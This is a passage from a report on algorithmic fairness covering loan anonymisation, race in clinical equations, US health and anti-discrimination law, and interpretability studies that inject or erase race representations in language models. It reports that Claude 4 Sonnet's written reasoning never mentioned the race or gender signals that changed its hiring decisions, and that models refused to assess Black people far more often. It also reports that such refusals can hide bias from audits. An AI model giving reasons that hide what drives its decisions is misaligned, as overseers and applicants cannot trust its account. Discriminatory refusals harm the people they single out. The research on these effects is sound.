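Hiding applicants' names helped minority borrowers on a loan platform in Singapore that passes applications to licensed lenders. Until September 2021 the lenders could see each applicant's name, which often indicates ethnicity. Poorya Kabir and Tianyue Ruan report in the World Bank's *Anonymous loan applications* that minority applicants were 10% less likely to receive an offer than otherwise identical Chinese applicants. They also got smaller loans, shorter repayment periods and higher interest rates.

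After the platform hid the names, the gap in offers disappeared and the differences in terms shrank. Minority applicants with high incomes gained the most, probably because lenders paid more attention to income. Most of the benefit lasted even though lenders still met applicants in person before giving final approval.

The Singapore result does not contradict the studies of lending models. Hiding names makes it harder for loan officers to act on prejudice. A model trained on repayment records has no prejudice of that kind, and its errors come from missing information or biased data. The result therefore supports hiding race from people who make a first selection, but is weaker evidence for hiding it from a model. It also only compares offers before and after a change, and Kabir and Ruan do not report whether loans to the different groups were equally profitable.

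### Race in clinical equations

Doctors use equations to estimate how well an organ works or how likely a patient is to die. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, many doctors have argued for removing it. By May 2026, medical societies had removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fracture risk because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

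Leaving race out of a model can make its predictions much less accurate. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compared models that predict lung function with and without race, using the UK Biobank, a British health database, and NHANES, a US health survey. Adding race reduced the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual values, by only 0.1% to 3.0% for white people. For Black people, the reduction depended on which other variables the model used.

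| Last variable added before race | Reduction in error for Black people, UK Biobank | Reduction in error for Black people, NHANES |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Waist circumference | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| Immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

Race contributed to the predictions partly by providing information about body shape. Two people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths, which affects the size of their lungs. In the American data, sitting height and waist circumference made race almost unnecessary, although its contribution rose again once the model included immigration status. In the British data, adding race last still removed about a quarter of the error. Better measurements can therefore partly replace race, and a clinic can measure sitting height without asking anyone's race.

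The smaller error may not benefit the patient. A lung equation sets the level that doctors regard as normal. Suppose a Black patient can breathe out 2.8 litres. If the race-neutral equation predicts 3.5 litres, the patient is at 80% of normal and may get further tests. If an equation that includes race predicts 3 litres, the same patient is at 93% and may go home. The lower figure may better predict what Black people in the data could breathe out, but if polluted air or poor housing had damaged some of their lungs, it would also make that damage look normal. The race-neutral equation can also do harm, because a patient who seems to have weak lungs may lose a job or be refused an operation.

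Race can count against patients more directly. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes a score that estimates the risk of dying in hospital from heart failure. Its developers used data from January 2005 to June 2007 on about 40,000 patients at about 200 hospitals. The score gives a Black patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient who is not Black. If a hospital reserves closer monitoring for patients with high scores, the Black patient is less likely to get it. That would be a mistake if the difference in risk in the old data no longer holds.

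The harm to patients was clearer with estimates of kidney function. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but the multiplier raised a Black patient's estimate to about 21, so the wait started later. In 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to identify Black patients who had lost waiting time in this way and to restore it.

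The economist Charles Manski and colleagues have defended the use of race in risk prediction. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes their dispute with critics who object that race is a social construct, that it does not cause the illness being predicted, that using it may worsen health inequities, and that many people find its use offensive. Manski and colleagues reply that a variable is useful for prediction if it is statistically associated with the outcome, whatever the reason for the association.

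That is a good answer to the objections about social construction and causes, at least while the model is used on the population its data came from. It is less convincing for the kidney equation, where the dispute was about what happened to patients on either side of a cut-off. A patient can be worse off under the more accurate equation if the cut-off is a poor guide to who needs help.

### The US rule on clinical tools

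US federal rules do not ban race from clinical tools. The main provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. These programmes must not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Fierce Healthcare reports that the rule covers tools for diagnosis, risk prediction and resource allocation, including algorithms that insurers use.

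A hospital's duty to identify tools depends on the tools' inputs. The hospital has to look for equations that include race, but not for a tool that uses none of the listed characteristics, even if that tool makes larger errors for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that tool. Many equations include age or sex, so a hospital has to identify them even if they leave out race.

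Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. Before that date, the American College of Radiology noted that changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made it less clear whether the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would enforce the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. The provision on clinical tools was not among them, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

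In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period. The provision on clinical tools is in separate regulations under Section 1557, but Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. It is therefore uncertain how far HHS would now act against a tool that harms one racial group without anyone intending it.

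### How the measure changes the answer

The studies differ more in what they count as less discriminatory than in the facts they report. Most of their results would look different under another reasonable measure of discrimination.

| Study | What counted as less discriminatory | Result | Another way to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coots and colleagues | Equal profits and calibrated risk estimates | The attribute helped | Black applicants' approval rate falls further behind |
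| Kelley and colleagues | Similar repayment rates among accepted women and men | The attribute helped | Women and men with the same file get different answers |
| World Bank | Equal offers for similar applications | Hiding the attribute helped | Loans to different groups may not be equally profitable |
| *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* | Smaller prediction errors for Black people | The attribute helped | Some patients may miss out on further tests |

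Even two measures of accuracy can conflict. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examined a model that predicts patient deaths. Its AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients, but its risk estimates were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The advantage in accuracy also disappeared when the comparison assumed the same death rate in both groups. African American patients made up only about 10% of the data, and about 10% of patients died, so the sample was too small to generalise from.

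The two results are compatible because an AUC for one group measures only how well the model ranks that group's members against each other. That might be enough for a hospital that treats a single group, but a hospital that puts all its patients in one queue also needs calibrated estimates for each group. If the model underestimates the risk of African American patients, they will wait behind white patients who are less ill, even if it ranks African American patients well among themselves.

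## Evidence from inside language models

The developer of a conventional lending model can leave out the column for sex. A language model receives a CV or loan application as text, and the applicant's name, college or wording may reveal race or sex. Researchers have therefore studied what happens to this information inside the model. Some have reduced bias by strengthening the model's representation of race, and others by erasing it.

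### Reading, injecting and erasing a concept

A language model splits text into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, and each layer changes it using the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the text.

No single number has to stand for race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that racial and ethnic concepts are spread across many internal units. Even so, researchers can often find a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers, that separates texts about one group from texts about another. They run the model on texts that differ only in the race a name suggests, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. If μ is this difference, u is the same direction scaled to length one, and h is the model's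 activations for a new text, they can do the following:

- **Read** the concept by calculating h·u, which measures how far the text lies along the direction. They can also copy the activations into a different prompt and see how the model's answer changes, a technique called activation patching.
- **Inject** it by adding the difference, h′ = h + αμ, where α sets the strength, or by replacing h with activations from a text that is clearly about race.
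- **Erase** it by removing that component, h′ = h − (h·u)u, so that every text has a reading of zero.
- **Neutralise** it by giving every text the same reading b, with h′ = h − (h·u − b)u. This is affine editing, and b is usually the midpoint between the groups.

Suppose CVs with names typical of Black Americans have an average reading of 8 along one direction in the model's representation, and those with names typical of white Americans average 2. Erasure sets every CV's reading to 0, which may be far from the values that normally occur in the model. Affine editing sets every reading to 5. Either way, this direction no longer distinguishes the groups, though other parts of the representation may still do so.

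### "Aligned but Blind"

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to avoid racism can make it overlook race, and that this increases some kinds of bias. They compared Meta's open Llama 3 models before and after alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

The study used 9,232 prompts in matched implicit and explicit forms. An implicit prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An explicit prompt asks how strongly the model agrees that black is related to revolver and white to wallet. Other prompts use pleasant and unpleasant words, or words for guilt and innocence. The bias score is the share of answers that link black with the negative words. An unbiased model should score about 0% on the explicit prompts, because it should reject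 the statements. On the implicit prompts, it has to pair the words somehow, so the neutral score is 50%.

| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The aligned model's implicit score was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt stated that the words were colours. It fell to 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake. A score below 50% means that the model linked the negative words more often with the white names. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt made race obvious.

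To check this, they looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

race-blind score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

A positive score means the copied activations favoured the answer "colour". The aligned model scored 0.188 for the ordinary prompts and 0.189 for prompts that mentioned colour, but −0.345 for names. The unaligned model scored −0.022 for the ordinary prompts, so it favoured neither answer. Sun and colleagues infer that a representation of race activates the restraint the model learned in alignment, but a representation of colour does not.

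If this is right, making the model represent race should reduce its bias. The researchers tested this on the aligned 8B model in two separate experiments. In one, they injected activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". In the other, they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little more) on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial.

| Llama 3 8B, aligned | Implicit bias | Distance from 50% |
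|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.3% | 47.3 points above |
| Race activations injected | 71.2% | 21.2 points above |
| Fine-tuned to recognise race | 42.4% | 7.6 points below |

Injection worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning also reduced explicit bias, but it made the model worse at following instructions. Fine-tuning all the layers raised the share of responses that offered positive remarks without answering the question from 0.7% to 16.8%. Fine-tuning only the early layers limited this share to 3.7% and reduced implicit bias just as much.

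These interventions are good evidence that the representation of race affects how the model pairs words. The explanation about restraint is less certain because the researchers did not observe the restraint itself. The fine-tuning examples included statements about racial disparities at work, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination as well as to recognise race. Unlike the 70B model, the 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it did not show the contrast between low explicit and high implicit bias that the experiments were meant to explain.

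The results cover one family of models and depend on two ambiguous words. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. A critic could reply that an association with the colour black is not a judgement about people. Word associations also may not predict real decisions, since a model that links "black" with "guilty" might still treat job applicants of different races alike.

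### Newer models and reasoning

Later tests suggest that models other than the original Llama 3 also show implicit bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared models on questions that signal a person's group indirectly. Among the open models, Llama-3.3-70B had the highest bias score, at 0.39, while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 0.23. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites earlier work in which explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as models grew larger.

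Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) measures how this reasoning affects the way models pair words, across fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

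| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT figures come from two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. For Claude, the researchers tested the same model, Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off.

Reasoning had the largest effect on the pairing of race with guilt and almost none on words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin-tone words were little affected because they have common meanings unrelated to people. This fits the idea that a model suppresses an association when it detects a social meaning. Reasoning also did not weaken associations between words unrelated to social groups, which again suggests that reasoning draws on values from training. But these studies tested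 only what the models wrote, so the evidence that alignment makes a model represent "black" as a colour still comes from Llama 3.

### Erasing race from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took the opposite approach and removed information about race and gender. They gave language models real CVs from IT workers, with the names changed to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

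These instructions worked in simple tests, where the gap between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in the four open models shown. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Gaps also appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

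The models' written reasoning did not reveal that race or gender had affected their decisions. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the signal of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who relies on a model's stated reasons could therefore miss this kind of discrimination.

Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in a separate set of artificial examples, then applied affine editing to every layer of the open models during the CV assessments. The researchers used the midpoint because complete erasure had made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.71 points for Gemma-3 12B.

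The method also worked when a CV had no name but mentioned a college. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Using a direction derived from other signals of race reduced this gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, although a college can also signal prestige or region. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found something similar in a lending task, where a model internally represented the names of Howard and Brigham Young University as strong signals of race.

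The hiring tests are closer to real decisions than word pairing is, but they compare only two races and two genders, and most of the prompts lacked job descriptions. They measure whether matched candidates get equal treatment, not whether the model picks good employees. A direction found with one prompt may also fail on another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, cut bias in a Gemma model by 37% to 57% by averaging its representations across races, but found that changing the prompt format could alter how the model represented race. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites the risk that reducing one kind of bias can make another worse, so a developer who edits a model's representation of race should recheck the results for other attributes.

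### Erasing without labels

Finding a direction normally requires examples labelled by group. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used people's self-descriptions instead. Their models predicted whether an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange was helpful, and the researchers wanted the predictions to depend less on who wrote the answer.

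For each answer they took the activations x for the question and answer, and the activations h for the writer's profile. They calculated the matrix

Ω = (1/n) Σ x hᵀ

which records how the two vary together. They then removed from x the 50 directions most closely related to the profiles. A profile that mentions a university in Nebraska, for example, helps identify directions related to location without anyone labelling the writer's country.

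The table compares this method with a similar one that used labels. The gap is how much the rate of correct predictions varies between groups, and lower is better.

| Attribute and site | Gap before | Gap, labels | Gap, profiles | Accuracy before | Accuracy, profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0% | 57.1% |
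| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 54.3% |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 63.6% | 61.7% |

Profiles worked well for country on the technical sites, but they did little for gender and worked less well than labels for engagement, a measure of how active a user is. The method also made the model less accurate. On the Mathematics site, it removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time because half of the answers were helpful.

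The method that used labels removed fewer directions, which may explain part of the difference between the methods. Shao and colleagues still needed group labels to measure the gaps, as Majumdar and colleagues did with faces. Shao's team guessed gender from display names. Profiles can contain personal information, so a developer who avoids collecting protected attributes may still process sensitive data.

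### When awareness and erasure could both work

Injection and erasure may both work because they address different faults. In the word-pairing tests, the harmful association seems to belong to "black" as a colour, and the model's avoidance of it depends on recognising race. Erasing race would leave the association in place and might make the model even less likely to avoid it. In the hiring tests, the names made race clear, and race affected the decision even though the model was instructed to ignore it. Removing the race signal helped there, but making it more prominent would not obviously do so.

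With clear racial names, Sun and colleagues' aligned model was slightly biased against white people, and the models in the hiring tests similarly favoured Black candidates. Recognising race seems to change the direction of bias without guaranteeing neutrality. Neither team reports trying the other's method on its own task, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Erasure can also do harm when the right answer depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions to test this. A model should distinguish between groups in only half of them. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Instructions to avoid bias sometimes made models worse at the new questions.

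Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often have the necessary knowledge but default to equal treatment. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, to decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, this method gave the best score for recognising relevant differences.

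Some of the "right" answers in these tests are contestable. In one dataset, the "right" answer is to favour efforts to recruit more Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, but an employer who followed that advice could face a discrimination claim. Still, the factual questions alone show that a general-purpose model needs some awareness of groups. Erasing race is easier to justify in a tool that only screens CVs than in a model that also answers questions about discrimination law.

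### Bias through refusal

A model can also avoid an openly biased judgement by refusing to judge. *Silenced Biases* (2025) argues that refusals can conceal a model's bias without removing it.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from such refusals. The researchers told recent OpenAI and Anthropic models that someone had drawn a chip from one of two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, and had reported its colour. The models had to decide how far to trust the report. A report trusted at 50% carries no information, so the researchers treated that answer as a refusal to assess the person. In the case with the widest gap, a model refused to assess 46% of people described as Black and 9% of those described as white.

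If π is the refusal rate and d is the average trust when the model does assess someone, overall trust is

(1 − π)d + π/2

If the models trusted 80% of the reporters they assessed in each group, overall trust would be about 66% for Black reporters and 77% for white ones with these refusal rates. Among the reporters they assessed, the models actually trusted Black reporters slightly more, so an audit that ignored refusals would wrongly find a small bias in favor of Black reporters.

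Warning the models that reports could be inaccurate roughly doubled refusals. Telling them to ignore the reporter's description made them refuse most reporters, including those with no description. Scoring the models against the truth over twelve rounds worked better, and by the last rounds the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of five set-ups. Because instructions like these can increase refusals, an employer should count refusals as outcomes when it tests a hiring tool.

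### Does an internal representation count as "use"?

A language model could represent an applicant's race but give the same answer when only the race changes. Whether such a model "uses" race matters for the argument that debiasing conflicts with the law, because that argument depends on "use" having one meaning. This is analysis, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-typical names and 27.13% of those with Black-typical names. But the difference between its internal activations for the two groups grew steadily until the second-to-last layer, then almost disappeared in the last.

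They then injected that difference into 32 approved applications with white names. At the highest strength, injecting it in some middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, injection mainly changed approvals for applicants with Black names.

The experiment shows that altering the representation can change a decision, but the largest alteration was 40 times the average difference between the groups. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also smaller, so the size of the alteration may explain part of the result. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether the model represents race, whether race changes its output, and whether anyone is treated worse as a result.

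In a hypothetical example, a company's model scores two CVs that are identical except for the name, which is typical of Black Americans on one and of white Americans on the other. Candidates need a score of 70 for an interview.

| Result | Is race represented? | Does the name change the output? | Is someone treated worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations differ, but both CVs score 72 | Yes | No | No |
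| The CVs score 71 and 72 | Yes | Yes | No, unless the company also ranks candidates |
| The CVs score 69 and 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model refuses to score one CV | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the candidate loses the chance of an interview |

The first result is weak evidence that a model uses a protected attribute in the sense that matters to discrimination law. Disparate treatment and direct discrimination both concern how someone is treated, and a recruiter does not discriminate merely by knowing a candidate's race. *discrimination in ML and law* explains that US investigators compare similarly situated people, such as two employees accused of the same misconduct. Giving a model a pair of matched CVs allows the same comparison. If representing an attribute were enough to count as using it, most language models that read names would be suspect, even if they treated everyone alike.

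However, a developer can't establish equal treatment from averages alone. In the mortgage test, 22 of the 1,500 pairs got different decisions, with 12 favouring the applicant with the white name and 10 the applicant with the Black name. The differences nearly cancel out in the average, but an applicant rejected because of their name could still complain of unequal treatment, though it would be unclear whether the cause was race or something else about the name.

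Swapping names can also miss other effects. If both CVs mention Howard University, the model may infer the same race for both regardless of the names. A model may also respond to any mention of race in the same way for every group. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers with and without information about race and gender, and found that including it shifted GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 98%. A model that gives equal answers in a simple test may also stop doing so when the prompt includes details about the employer, as Karvonen and Marks found.

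Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should test a model's internals as well as its outputs. This is a sensible safety check, because a representation that can change decisions may do so after an update or in a new setting. But that does not mean the representation already amounts to discrimination. According to *Developments in the Law*, the most common approach to regulating AI bias focuses on outputs. Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* notes that the law is better suited to cases with a human actor, a discernible motive and a legible decision, and an activation provides none of these.

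*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) examined neural networks trained to be fair by equalising selection rates and concluded that they treated people differently by group, which may be disparate treatment. This can happen even when the protected attribute is not an input, as in Lipton and colleagues' hiring example.

Affine editing moves each CV by h·u − b, so the size of the correction depends on how strongly that CV signals race. A strict critic could say that the system estimates every candidate's race and acts on it. The developer could answer that every CV goes through the same formula and ends up with the same race reading, so the edit makes race matter less to the decision. This is a stronger defence than a lender has for group thresholds, which deliberately apply different standards to men and women. But it still depends on the results, because the edit may also remove other information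 and leave some candidates worse off.

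## When American law treats debiasing as discrimination

The claim that debiasing conflicts with the law assumes that the law forbids using protected attributes. The United States has several such bans rather than a single rule, and they are worded differently and bind different organisations. Kim wrote in 2022 that no court had yet decided whether developers may use race to debias a model, so lawyers reason from cases about promotion exams, university admissions, recruitment and voting maps.

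### Where the bans come from

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause applies only to public bodies, such as a state university or a parole board. Private companies are subject to statutes, and which statute applies depends on what the company is deciding.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Public bodies | Classifying people by race or sex without a strong enough reason |
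| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Private and public employers | Deciding about a worker because of race, sex or another listed characteristic, and adjusting test scores by group |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Treating a credit applicant worse because of a listed characteristic |
| Fair Housing Act | People who sell, let or finance homes | Treating a buyer, tenant or borrower worse because of a listed characteristic |

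Kim finds the same two-step structure in constitutional law and Title VII. A court first asks whether a public body applied a racial classification, or whether an employer treated someone worse because of race. If not, the claim fails. If so, the defendant needs a legal justification, and few justifications succeed. Most of the scholarly dispute about debiasing concerns the first step.

Lenders and landlords have less legal guidance than employers. In the leading cases, courts interpret the Constitution and Title VII, and some of the rules they apply, such as the ban on adjusting test scores, exist only in employment law.

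The law is also less strict about classifying people by sex than by race. Under the Constitution, a public body can classify people by sex if this substantially serves an important objective, which is easier to show than the justification required for race. Employers also have slightly more freedom to treat people differently by sex. Bent notes that courts have let them require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women because the courts considered the two standards equally demanding.

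### Race in decisions by public bodies

When a public body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The body must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. The test is the same whichever race benefits, so intending to help a disadvantaged group does not make it easier to pass.

In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan undergraduate admissions system that automatically gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed a place. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, decided the same year, it upheld the law school's system, in which admissions officers read each file individually and considered race as one factor. *Gratz* matters more to a model builder because a model turns every input into numbers. Ho and Xiang conclude that these cases bar formal,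 quantitative weights for race, whatever their purpose.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) left little of *Grutter* in force. The Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered race as one factor among many. It found their aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. It also reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others.

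A fairness constraint has a measurable aim, which answers the first objection. The second objection applies to any model that allocates a fixed number of jobs or places. It applies less clearly to criminal justice because, as Kim points out, prison is not a scarce resource that groups compete for. A court can correct a score that overstates the risk posed by Black defendants without detaining more white defendants.

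In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state's use of race to comply with an anti-discrimination statute. A federal judge had held that Louisiana's congressional map, with one majority-Black district out of six, probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The state drew a second such district, and other voters sued. The Court held 6–3 that the new map was unconstitutional. It accepted for the first time that compliance with the Act can be a compelling interest, but it read the Act as imposing liability only when the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. On that reading, the Act did not require the second district, so the state had no justification for it.

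This makes it harder for a public agency to justify debiasing a model as a precaution. A court had ruled that Louisiana would probably lose if it kept the old map, but that ruling did not protect the state because the court turned out to be wrong about the statute. An agency that retrains a benefits model by race because its lawyers fear a discrimination claim has weaker grounds than Louisiana had.

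The Court also restated that it has accepted only two justifications outside voting. One is avoiding serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The other is remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and the public body needs a "strong basis in evidence" that its remedy is necessary. Discrimination by society in general does not count, so an agency could not defend a race-aware model by showing that Black applicants have lower incomes because of discrimination by other people.

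*Callais* does not decide what private companies may do. It also concerns voting maps, which have their own rule that a challenger must show race was the state's main consideration. In most other areas, the Court wrote, "any use of race in government decisionmaking generally triggers strict scrutiny". That sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that public bodies may use race freely as long as they do not sort individuals by it.

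### Promotion exams and hiring

Title VII forbids employers from rejecting someone "because of" race or sex. The case cited most often in debates about debiasing is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which an employer committed disparate treatment while trying to avoid liability for disparate impact.

New Haven held written and oral exams for promotion in its fire department, and some candidates spent months and a good deal of money preparing. Bent recounts that the ten people eligible for eight lieutenant posts were all white, and the nine eligible for seven captain posts were white or Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared that minority firefighters would sue over the exams' disparate impact. Firefighters who had passed sued instead, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The Court concluded that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring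 candidates were white", and that its good intentions did not change this.

An employer may take such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides unequal results, the employer needs reason to believe that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative existed. New Haven could show only the unequal results. A company is in the same position if it knows only that its screening model passes women at half the rate of men.

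The Court had no such objection to what the city's contractor did before the exam. The contractor had interviewed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when it analysed the job, and had put two minority assessors on every panel of three. The Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance regardless of race.

Scholars disagree about how to apply this distinction to models. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Deborah Hellman, 2020) reports that the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst think *Ricci* stops an employer from changing a model after seeing its disparate impact. Hellman and Kim think the case protects only identifiable people who relied on an announced test, so an employer may still change a model for future applicants. Their reading explains why the Court approved of the careful design and condemned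 the cancellation. It also suits predictive models, because applicants rarely study for them. But the Court's statement about intent was broad, and Bent relies on it to argue that any race-aware constraint is a decision made because of race.

In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to bar employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The amendment targeted race-norming, which means grading candidates against others of their own race.

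Bent shows how far the ban reaches with a hypothetical city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test. The written exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test only for everyone else. The city might want to count the written exam for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of everyone else's. That could make the scores more accurate for both groups, but it would be illegal, and neither a business reason nor an affirmative action plan would excuse it.

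The ban covers a predictive model only if the model's score is the result of a "test". Kim suggests that it might not be if the model uses the kind of information found on a CV instead of answers to set tasks. An online game that measures reaction times looks much more like a test. An employer that combines both kinds of data in one score would take a considerable risk if it adjusted that score by group.

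The Court has also made it easier for members of majority groups to sue. In *Ames*, a heterosexual woman said that her gay supervisor had refused her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Seward & Kissel's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects heightened “background circumstances” burden for Title VII plaintiffs* (2025) reports that two lower courts had ruled for the employer without a trial because they required more evidence from majority-group plaintiffs than from others. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement in June 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that five federal appeals circuits had imposed it. More such claims may now reach trial in those circuits.

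Under *Ames*, a man who blames his rejection on a fairness constraint needs no more evidence than a woman who blames hers on a biased model. The Court did not address whether debiasing is discrimination.

### Does debiasing need a defence at all?

Bent argues that an employer who adds a race-aware fairness constraint has probably committed disparate treatment unless it can justify the constraint. If a developer tells a computer only to pick good employees, nobody may have intended the disparities it produces. But a developer who adds a constraint on race has deliberately brought race into the decision. On Bent's reading of *Ricci*, a benevolent reason for adding the constraint matters only when the employer tries to justify it.

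One possible justification is the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires, but an employer who believes its model predicts job performance well will struggle to argue that the model would be unlawful without the constraint. The other is affirmative action, which the Supreme Court allowed in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who made up 39% of the local workforce but 1.83% of the plant's skilled craftworkers. The Court upheld the plan because it broke down old patterns of segregation, did not unnecessarily harm white workers, and was temporary. It applied the same reasoning to sex in 1987.

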